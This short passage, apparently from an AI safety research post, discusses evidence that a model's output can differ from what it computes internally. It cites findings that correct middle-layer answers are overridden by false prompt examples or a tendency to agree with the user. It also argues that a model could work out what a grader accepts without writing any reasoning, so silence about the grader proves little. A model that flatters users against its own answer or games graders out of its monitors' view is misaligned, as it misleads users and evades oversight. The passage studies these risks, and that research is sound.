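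There are signs that a language model's output can differ from the answer it computes internally. Sandmann and colleagues cite findings that the right answer can be readable in a model's middle layers but then be overridden in its last layers, either by false examples in the prompt or by a tendency to agree with the user.

If a model never mentions the grader, that is also weak evidence that it isn't considering the grader. Language models can solve some problems without writing down any reasoning, and working out what a simple grader will accept may be one of them.
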